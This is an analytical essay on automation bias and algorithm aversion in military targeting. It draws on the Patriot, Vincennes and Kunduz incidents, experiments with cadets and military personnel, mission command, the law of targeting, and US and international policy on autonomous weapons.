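Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies threats and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET study, reports that US Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that operators have very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile.

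In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The software of a US Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The operators fired and killed both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found several contributing causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The aircraft's identification transponder did not reply to the operators' query because it had a fault, which the aircrew probably could not see. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators had to reach their headquarters through a neighbouring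 battery and did not have the full air picture. They had about one minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and included little on Iraq's own weapons or on recognising false alarms.

The symbol on the screen, the track's direction and the missing reply all indicated a missile. The wider air picture contained contrary evidence, but the operators could not see it. They did know that many coalition aircraft were flying. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the war and nine Iraqi ballistic-missile attacks. If software mistook only one sortie in 4,500 for a ballistic missile, it would report about as many false missiles as real ones. The people who set the criteria and the training could have considered this before the war more easily than an operator with a minute to act.

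The Tornado case is therefore a poor example of automation bias by the test that Jovchevski and colleagues propose. The operators could check the classification only by waiting, and the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But operators who believed a missile was about to hit them had a strong reason not to wait.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation found that the operators had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that after the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When a ballistic missile appeared on the screen, an officer ordered the launchers to be made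 ready, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired.

By then, Patriot units had reason to know that the software could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing a 2004 paper by the engineer Mary Cummings, also write that operators followed the system's classifications even though they had noticed that some displays were wrong. Knowing that the system makes such errors is a reason to trust all its reports less, but it doesn't show that a particular track is an aircraft. If Scharre's account is right, the officer acted on a wrong report by preparing to fire, but nobody separately decided to shoot.

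Kahn and colleagues nevertheless treat the Patriot shootdowns as a case of automation bias and trace that bias to the Army's choices. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged operators to react quickly and trust the system. The Defense Science Board blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including the operating philosophy, the displays and the software. These findings make it plausible that operators would have overlooked contrary evidence if they had had it, but don't establish that either crew had such evidence and ignored it.

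## Rejecting a correct report, and which error is more common

Trusting a system too little can get people killed, just as trusting it too much can. Patriot crews who ignored every missile warning in 2003 would not have shot down any friendly aircraft, but they would not have fired at Iraq's real missiles either. Suppose the sergeant's device at the fictional farm shows a hostile track behind the barn. The sergeant looks at the quiet yard, decides that the system is wrong again and leads the patrol past the barn into an ambush.

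Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement or another person's advice, although the algorithm is more reliable.

### Algorithm aversion and justified confidence

People who reject a correct report do not always show algorithm aversion. By the earlier formula for two sources that disagree, a soldier who is right 99% of the time should overrule a system that is right 95% of the time, even though the system will be right in 16% of their disputes. Rejecting a correct report shows aversion only if the system is more reliable than the soldier on that kind of question. For example, a clear view of the yard gives a soldier good reason to doubt a report about the yard, but not a report about the ground behind the barn.

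Soldiers who reject a report when the system is the better source may be overconfident in their own judgement rather than averse to algorithms. A sergeant who would also have ignored a radio warning from the neighbouring platoon is overconfident, and replacing the software with a human analyst would not help. Researchers can test for this by giving two groups the same advice, telling one that it comes from a person and the other that it comes from an algorithm.

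In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overrated the precision of their own information than because they underrated the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. One person can therefore check too little and still give the system's report too little weight.

Seeing a system fail can also make people reluctant to use it. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, people chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

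### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Alerts about rare dangers are often false even when the detector is good. Suppose an enemy drone approaches a position in 10 of 1,000 hours. The system sounds an alert in 9 of those 10 hours, and also in 50 of the 990 hours with no drone. Only 9 of its 59 alerts, or 15%, are real. If engineers raise the detection threshold, the system might sound 10 false alerts and 6 real ones. The share of alerts that are real rises to 38%, but the system misses 4 drones instead of 1.

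After many false alarms, soldiers respond to alerts more slowly or less often. After several missed threats, they stop treating the system's silence as a sign of safety and watch the sky themselves. The psychologist Joachim Meyer called acting on an alert "compliance" and relaxing during silence "reliance". The two can change separately, so soldiers may ignore the system's alerts while still relying on its silence.

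False alarms may harm people's use of a warning system more broadly than misses do. In a 2007 laboratory study by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley, misses reduced only reliance, which is people's willingness to trust the system when it is silent. False alarms affected both reliance and compliance, which is people's willingness to act on an alarm. One plausible reason is that people notice a false alarm when it happens but may never learn of a miss.

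People often respond to about the same share of alerts as they expect to be real. James Bliss and colleagues found this pattern in about nine in ten participants in a 1995 experiment. This is a poor policy when soldiers can't tell real alerts from false ones. If one alert in four is real and they respond to one in four at random, they ignore three-quarters of the real ones. With the earlier 5% threshold for taking cover, they should take cover every time, even when they are right that an alert is probably false.

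The effect does not appear everywhere. In 2009 Wickens and colleagues examined recordings from five American air traffic control centres, where nearly half of the collision alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore real ones. They could see the aircraft on their own radar displays and had often started to deal with a conflict before the alert sounded. A sergeant who cannot see behind the barn has no such way to tell real alerts from false ones.

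### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Civilian and military aircraft shared the airport. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles at the Airbus and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's crew believed the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

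Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation, compared the crew's accounts with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. Crew members had reported over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. Aegis had measured the altitude correctly throughout, and its recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor. When the ship launched its missiles, the aircraft was flying above 12,000 feet at about 380 knots.

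Kahn and colleagues' *What is Human in Judgment?* says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. Fogarty's report does not support that. Aegis supplied the position, altitude, speed and transponder replies, but people had to decide what type of aircraft it was. Although the data fitted an airliner, the track was labelled "unknown, assumed enemy", the label the crew used for unidentified aircraft coming from Iran.

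The transponder evidence was also mixed. The airliner transmitted a code in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. One operator reported a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with F-14s. The operator had left the equipment's range setting on Bandar Abbas airport while the airliner flew away from it, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there. If so, the operator attributed a real signal to the wrong aircraft.

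Why people reported a descent is less certain. The large display screens in the ship's control room did not show altitude. Operators had to read it as a number on a smaller display and work out the trend by comparing readings. Fogarty's report suggests that after the Mode II reply, an operator unconsciously distorted the data to fit the expected attack, and it calls this "scenario fulfillment". Kristen Dotterway's 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School proposes another cause. The system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

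The nearby frigate USS Sides also tracked the airliner, and its captain judged that it was not a threat. Officers with similar radar data could therefore reach the opposite conclusion, although the comparison is imperfect because gunboats were not attacking his ship.

The captain of the Vincennes, Will Rogers, had under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. His crew told him the aircraft was descending, and nothing in the investigation suggests that he saw on a screen that it was climbing and overruled the system. Correct data was lost between the sensor and the decision, partly because people interpreted it to fit what they expected, which is a different failure from preferring human judgement to an algorithm's.

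### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

In Kunduz, Afghanistan, a targeting system first gave a crew the wrong location and then the right one. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital and killed at least 42 people. The intended target was an Afghan intelligence service headquarters about 450 metres away, which Afghan forces believed the Taliban held.

The US military's investigation, which Central Command published in April 2016, reconstructed what the targeting system displayed. The crew believed that someone had fired a missile at the aircraft, so they moved to an orbit several miles further out than normal. The sensors were less accurate at that distance, and when the crew entered the coordinates of the headquarters, the system pointed to an open field more than 300 metres away from it. The crew saw that this was wrong and looked nearby for a building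 that matched the verbal description Afghan troops had given the American ground team, and the nearest large building was the hospital.

When the gunship returned to its planned orbit, the system matched the same coordinates to the intelligence headquarters. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, said that the crew remained fixated on the physical description and did not rely on the coordinates at that point. The crew opened fire on the hospital at 02:08.

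The crew had good reason to reject the first indication, since nobody would mistake a field for a headquarters, but they were wrong to reject the second. The same coordinates had now led to two places, so one indication had to be wrong, and the second was made at a distance where the sensors worked better. The description was weak evidence because it also fitted the hospital. The crew's behaviour resembles what Dietvorst and colleagues found in people who had seen a model fail, although nobody can show that the earlier failure caused it.

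Other information that could have corrected the crew was missing or went unused. They had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list, and a fault had cut their electronic link to headquarters. Just before firing, they radioed the target's coordinates to headquarters, where staff had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched the hospital's. The crew had also seen no hostile activity at the target.

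Neither the ship nor the gunship carried anything like today's machine-learning systems. The two cases also can't show how often people reject correct information, because investigators examine disasters, and most rejections of correct reports don't cause one. If a sergeant disbelieves a correct report that the route is clear and takes the patrol a longer way, the patrol loses twenty minutes, so nobody is likely to investigate.

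### The West Point experiment

"More common" can refer to the number of errors or to how readily people make them. Suppose a system gives 950 correct reports and 50 wrong ones, and soldiers reject only 4% of the correct reports but follow 60% of the wrong ones. They make 38 errors by rejecting correct reports and 30 by following wrong ones. Rejection is the more common error by count, although these soldiers tend strongly to follow the system.

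Kahn and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two errors in May 2025. A course director at the US Military Academy at West Point invited 529 cadets to take a survey, and 236 completed it in return for a small course bonus. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from an earlier survey in nine countries, which *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes.

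Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. They then did ten test rounds, the first five easier than the rest. Each test round had a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After answering, participants usually received a second opinion and could keep or change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

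For the comparison of errors, they used only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide. They report these results:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Correct advice "rejected" | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |

In the table, both groups reject correct advice far more often than they follow wrong advice. But these rates are shares of all trials, whether the advice was correct or wrong, so they understate how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it. Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the wrong-advice trials alone. It estimates that cadets followed the advice in 8.3% of them and civilians in 18.2%, about twice the rates in the table.

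The figures for rejected advice have a more serious problem. The paper describes selecting only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the figures seem to include trials in which it agreed. Five easy rounds for 236 cadets make 1,180 trials, and the AI should have advised in four-ninths of them, or about 524. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only half of those, or about 262, yet the table lists 516. The civilian figures have the same problem. The table lists 1,592 trials, when the AI should have advised in about 1,560 and contradicted the first answer in about 780.

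The paper defines following advice as switching to it, so "rejected" almost certainly includes trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who correctly answered "friendly", got "friendly" from the AI and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

The advice was presumably correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, they would have had a wrong first answer and correct advice in only about 59 trials. They could then have rejected correct advice in at most 12% of all trials, instead of 44.4%. The same calculation gives at most 24% for the civilians. Time pressure may have made first answers less accurate, which would raise both limits. Even so, the table can't show that participants rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

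The real rejections also probably do not show algorithm aversion. The AI was right only half the time, so a cadet who was right 77% of the time did better by ignoring it. The cadets did not know this. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets responded reasonably to the descriptions, but the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one.

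Cadets switched about as often for the AI (6.5%) as for the human analyst (6.1%), so their tendency to keep their own answers was hardly specific to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The switching rates are uncertain because the paper's summary statistics give an overall rate of 14% for cadets.

The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers, so they had little reason to defend their first answer. The difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of a person's skill.

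The civilians also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by 2025 many students had seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not depend on technical knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. They suggest that the cadets' military and AI training helped, but admit they can't prove it. In their model, knowledge of AI and experience with it did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

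### Nine countries and 9,000 adults

Horowitz and Kahn's full survey covered about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It used the same aircraft task. After receiving advice, people changed their answer in 23% of cases.

With AI advice, the rate depended on people's knowledge and experience of AI. In the statistical model, it was 20% for those with the least background, peaked at 25% for those in the middle, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as slight algorithm aversion among people who know almost nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot. They compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

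But a switch can also correct a mistake, so a rate of 16% is better than 25% only if the people who switch less are rejecting mainly bad advice. The survey offers some evidence that they are. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. However, few people were at the top of that scale, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both of the survey's knowledge questions about AI correctly.

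People who got every practice round right switched less often after AI advice (18% of cases) than those who got none right (over 25%). How the AI was described made little difference to the least skilled, but the most skilled switched more often when it was described as well tested (20%) than as still in testing (16%). A soldier who is good at recognising vehicles may therefore pay more attention to a system's record than one who is guessing.

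### Strike approvals by Israeli personnel

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied a decision closer to combat, whether to approve a strike. They built a replica of a military's AI targeting system and ran two experiments. In total, 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

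Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants in a study were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was largest for strikes likely to cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky notes that much legal and ethical writing on targeting assumes such bias, but he also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

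The result shows a preference for human sources. Whether that preference is an error depends on how reliable each source is, and hesitating over a strike that would kill many civilians may be right even if the AI is usually correct. The comparison also doesn't rule out careless approval. For example, if officers approved 80% of the bad strikes recommended by a human and 70% of those recommended by an AI, they would count as averse to the algorithm but would still be approving most of its bad recommendations.

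*Black Box Warfare* concludes that explanations promote more thoughtful evaluation, but a plausible explanation could also raise approval of a wrong target. Higher approval is therefore an improvement only when the recommendation is right.

These findings are hard to compare with behaviour in war. A reader commenting on Schneier's post cites reports that Israeli operators approved some of Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds are probably wrong, and attribute the results to the levels of confidence that commanders chose to accept. Even if the reports are right, operators working under a commander's rules and a heavy workload could approve suggestions quickly and still say in a survey that they distrust AI.

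### What American officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which the officers rated imaginary cases whose features varied at random, so that he could estimate how much each feature affected the ratings. The officers trusted AI more when its use was non-lethal, it was precise, people kept some control over it, and international bodies oversaw it. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

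*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier summary, reports that service members generally questioned the merits of human-machine teaming in a hypothetical war with a major power. This is some evidence that officers don't defer to machines uncritically. But people may not act on the caution they express. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message wrote afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

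The survey was about strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad. Lushenko argues that officers' attitudes probably carry over to tactical decisions, but a war-college student judging an imaginary system has different information from a sergeant who has used a real one for three weeks and watched it fail twice.

### Fear, fatigue and direct sight

These experiments put no one in danger. A participant who misidentified an aircraft lost nothing, and one who took longer over a strike decision did not leave a patrol exposed. Fear could make soldiers either more or less likely to respond to the device. A frightened sergeant might take cover at every alert, or might watch the one window where the danger seems to be and stop noticing the device.

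The experiments also left out fatigue. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, while Campbell named fatigue and a high tempo of operations as contributing factors at Kunduz. Tired soldiers may skip checks and accept what the screen shows, or they may ignore alerts after a night of false ones.

The largest difference between the cadets' task and the farmhouse case is what each person can see directly. The cadets saw a partly hidden picture for a few seconds and had three defined features to look for. The sergeant can use binoculars, move to another wall, ask a second soldier or wait for the figure to move. Someone who sees what looks like a rifle move behind a curtain may trust that observation far more than a cadet trusts a guess about a wing tip. That confidence would help when the system is wrong, but it would do harm when the sergeant has mistaken a broom for a rifle.

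The Army could measure both errors in a field exercise that records where everyone is. Assessors could plant a few wrong reports among the correct ones and have soldiers state what they saw before looking at the device. They would then count only the cases in which a soldier's statement conflicted with the device's report, separately for correct and wrong reports. They would also need separate counts for soldiers who had slept and soldiers who had been awake for two days.

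## Who has the authority to decide, and who is responsible

A report has no authority of its own. The sergeant at the fictional farmhouse can disbelieve the green outline without disobeying anyone, because nobody ordered the sergeant to believe it. Soldiers may still treat a report as an order because it arrives through the chain of command, on the same screen as the company commander's instructions, and the commander sees the same map. The sergeant may reason that the commander can see the patrol walking towards a house marked clear and would have radioed if anything were wrong. The commander, who is following thirty other symbols, may assume that the patrol would have radioed if the house looked occupied. Each may then take the other's silence as confirmation that the house is clear, although nobody has checked it.

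An organisation's rules can add to the pressure to follow a system's output. Jovchevski and colleagues describe workplaces where people must write a long justification for departing from the output and none for following it. They also cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom thought software for predicting reoffending was not particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced the professional risk of their decisions. A sergeant who expects to be questioned only after overruling the system's map has the same incentive. This incentive differs from automation bias because it can affect someone who does not trust the system.

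### Mission command

The US Army uses mission command to deal with orders that no longer fit the facts. Pfaff quotes its definition as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". The commander explains the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates some choice about how to achieve it. Under Army doctrine, subordinates should follow the plan until they realise it no longer suits the situation, and then act on their own initiative within the commander's intent.

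Suppose the captain has ordered the patrol to cross the farmyard and reach the bridge by 07:30 so that a supply convoy can cross at 08:00. If the sergeant sees an armed man upstairs, he or she can take the patrol round by a ditch, because the yard was only a way to get to the bridge. The sergeant should tell the captain about the man and the new route. The sergeant can't give up on reaching the bridge just because the farm looks dangerous, or enter the neighbouring platoon's area, where soldiers might fire at unexpected movement. If the radio works and the patrol is safe behind a wall, the sergeant has little reason to act before asking the captain.

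This works only if the sergeant knows the purpose. An arrow through the yard gives a route but no information about the convoy, so a sergeant with only the arrow can't tell whether a forty-minute detour would defeat the plan. A shared map can also tempt a senior commander who can't see the window to direct the patrol step by step.

In *Trust in AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that commanders must understand AI well enough to challenge it as well as work with it. In their view, the hardest part of building trust is the organisation around the software, including its command structure and culture.

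### The argument for the soldier on the spot

Mission command gives the sergeant some discretion but doesn't settle whether to use it against the system's report. One argument for giving the soldier the final say has three premises:

1. The soldier has information that the system lacks.
2. Nobody else can check that information in time.
3. The soldier bears the consequences of a mistake.

The system lacks the sergeant's 06:50 sighting because its last footage is from 06:10. A view of the quiet yard, however, adds almost nothing to a report about the ground behind the barn. New information also has to be good enough to change the conclusion. The F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 had a view of the helicopters that nobody else had, but misidentified them.

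Whether anyone else can check depends mainly on how long the patrol can safely wait. The sergeant has seconds in the open yard, but behind a wall the patrol may have ten minutes, enough for another soldier to look from a different angle or for battalion to send back the drone.

The premise about consequences is true of a decision to take cover, but if the sergeant wrongly decides to shoot, the family in the house bears most of the consequences. Personal danger also doesn't make a soldier's judgement more accurate. Such danger supports a claim to self-protection, by stopping, hiding or going round, much more strongly than a claim to decide alone who in the house may be killed.

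### The argument for the system

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. The system has a better record than the soldier on questions like this.
2. That record applies to the present case.
3. The soldier knows nothing relevant that the system has not already taken into account.

If all three are true, the soldier will be right more often by following the report. The record has to cover the kind of question in dispute, and the Army has published no such record for NGC2.

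A system's good record may also stop applying when the weather changes, the enemy builds better decoys or a supplier replaces the model. It is hard to define a good record for plans and assessments of enemy intent. Pfaff points out that the best available plan may fail and that a plan based on a spurious correlation may succeed. A soldier therefore has more reason to defer to the system about where a truck is than about what its driver intends.

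The premise that the soldier adds nothing is plausible when an analyst reviews the same footage the system used, but false when a sergeant sees a man arrive after the footage ended. It becomes plausible again if the sergeant enters the sighting into the system, a drone films through the same window, and the system takes both into account.

| Situation | Weak point in the case for the soldier | Weak point in the case for the system |
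|---|---|---|
| Armed figure at the window; "clear" is forty minutes old | None for taking cover; for firing, others in the house bear the cost | The sighting is newer than the footage |
| Recent hostile track behind the barn; the yard looks quiet | The patrol can't see behind the barn | None, if the system is reliable about such tracks |
| The map shows a launcher; the patrol sees canvas and timber | None, if the patrol is close enough to be sure | The system has no close view, and its record may not cover decoys |
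| The patrol is behind a wall; a drone can return in five minutes | Somebody else can check in time | New footage may change the report |
| A gun crew ten kilometres away doubts a target | The crew has no view of the target | Its record may not cover this kind of target |
| The device recommends a route | The patrol may not know what lies further along it | Nobody can easily score past plans as right or wrong |

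Both arguments also need to explain why being right gives authority to decide. A lieutenant may know less about engines than a mechanic and still decide whether the platoon moves. The better source should have more influence on what the sergeant believes, but the captain decides how much discretion the sergeant has, within legal limits.

### The law of targeting

The law of armed conflict restricts attacks, but it doesn't require the sergeant to be certain before taking cover, so the rules on doubt matter only once someone considers firing. The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which more than 170 states have joined. The United States signed but never ratified the protocol, although it accepts that some of the same rules bind it as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states.

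Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A targeting staff that selects a building days in advance can look for recent images, while a sergeant under fire can't. If a device could display the original footage within ten seconds, checking it would arguably become feasible for more people, and the law would then require it of them.

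The same article requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The official commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross applies this duty above all to the people carrying out the attack. Suppose a gun crew is preparing to fire at the farm and the sergeant sees children in the yard. Once the crew learns of the children, it must stop, even if the map shows a hostile symbol there. The rule therefore depends on a working link between the person who sees the children and the people who can stop the attack. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* likewise treats cancelling or suspending an attack in response to new information as a precaution.

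Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces to consider a person a civilian if they are in doubt. Article 52 requires them to presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use if they are in doubt about that. The treaty doesn't say how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the rule on persons applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that the rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

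From 2015 to 2023, the Pentagon's manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Since a revision in July 2023, it has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This brings the manual closer to the treaty, though the American wording may let weaker evidence overcome the presumption.

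In the earlier farmhouse calculation, an old "clear" report and a sighting gave a 62.5% chance that an enemy was inside. Neither the treaty nor the manual defines "doubt" as a percentage, so that figure alone doesn't settle whether the sergeant could lawfully fire. International judges have asked whether it was reasonable, in the attacker's circumstances and with the information available, to believe that the target was a combatant. If the patrol sees only a man carrying a long object behind a curtain, there is a great deal of doubt about whether he is a combatant. If he aims a rifle at them, there is much less doubt, and the soldiers may also have a right to defend themselves.

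### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on human judgement is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. According to the Pentagon's summary at the time of the revision, designers must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care.

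Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't make clear what an appropriate level is or who determines it. The group also noted that the new version replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official attributed the change to the department's style guide. Lawfare explains that the directive sets out when a weapon with more autonomy needs an extra review before development. The directive bans no particular type of weapon.

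The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons generally doesn't cover a map that only informs soldiers. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the directive's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that such weapons are "certainly not synonymous with artificial intelligence".

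But the directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those that identify possible targets for an operator to choose from. Software that marks a farmhouse for a patrol is probably not covered, but it could be if it is part of a weapon and sends targets to the weapon's operator.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous, and so needs extra review, depends on who selects the target. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and an officer approves each after a few seconds. Officially, the officer selected them, so the weapon doesn't count as autonomous and avoids the review, even though the software may have made nearly every choice.

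The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

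The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine states that people now initiate actions, and it envisions future systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply any. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

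Congress may put some of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's defence bill that would require ways for people to supervise and stop a system, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a database of failures and near misses. The records could help investigators trace a wrong target back through the software, if the final law covers software that only proposes targets.

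The House bill is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. The House passed it in July 2026, but the Senate had not taken up its own version by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills will expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027.

### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers AI systems that only inform soldiers. The United States launched it in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Its description of military AI includes decision-support systems and the fusion of intelligence and surveillance data, so it applies to a sergeant using an NGC2 handset. Endorsing states pledge to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand the systems'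 limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. But the declaration is not legally binding and creates no body to check whether states carry out the training.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have a narrower scope. States hold them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of experts there has been drafting elements of a possible agreement by consensus, so a single state can block a result. Drafts from 2025 describe weapons that identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. A system that leaves both the choice of target and the firing to people does not fit that description.

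The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026, and states would still have to negotiate and ratify any treaty. Separately, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2024 on military AI, including uses other than weapons. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI and asks states for their views, but it creates no new duties.

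### Negligence and surrendered judgement

Suppose the patrol crosses the yard and the man upstairs kills two soldiers. If the sergeant never glanced at the windows, Jovchevski and colleagues would call that failure negligence. The sergeant intended no harm, but a patrol leader has a duty to look and should have known better.

Jovchevski and colleagues would say the sergeant surrendered their own judgement if they saw the man but crossed because the map showed "clear". They argue that a system's being usually right is not enough to justify a decision about life and death. Armies keep a person in such decisions to weigh the facts of the particular case, and someone who relies only on the system's general record is no longer doing that. They consider the resulting error more morally troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous weapon to which someone had openly delegated the decision.

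Jovchevski and colleagues' argument is stronger for firing than for forming a belief, because a sergeant who weighs the sighting against the system's record has used judgement in deciding what to believe. They accept that deference can be rational when a system greatly outperforms people at a task they can't verify, and that one error need not destroy a person's trust. They object when someone keeps deferring after repeated errors, such as a sergeant who has found people in five houses the system marked "clear" and still trusts it about the sixth.

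The comparison with an autonomous weapon is more doubtful. A person who approves nine wrong strikes may still stop the tenth, which nobody could do if the weapon acted alone. But a person who approves everything can falsely reassure commanders and the public that someone is checking the strikes.

### Blame for faults of design or command

A soldier who fires because the map shows a hostile symbol can't claim to have obeyed an order, since nobody gave one. The soldier's defence would be an honest mistake about the facts. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, so an honest mistake usually rules out that charge. US military law can still punish a soldier for neglecting a duty. Commanders can be liable for subordinates' crimes that they should have known about and failed to prevent, but a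 soldier's honest mistake may not be a crime.

Many people may have contributed to the deaths at the farm. An engineer gave the map no symbol for "unknown", an official accepted the software without testing it on houses, and a battalion officer sent the drone elsewhere. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that blame in such cases tends to fall on the last person who could have acted, even if that person had little control over the system. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

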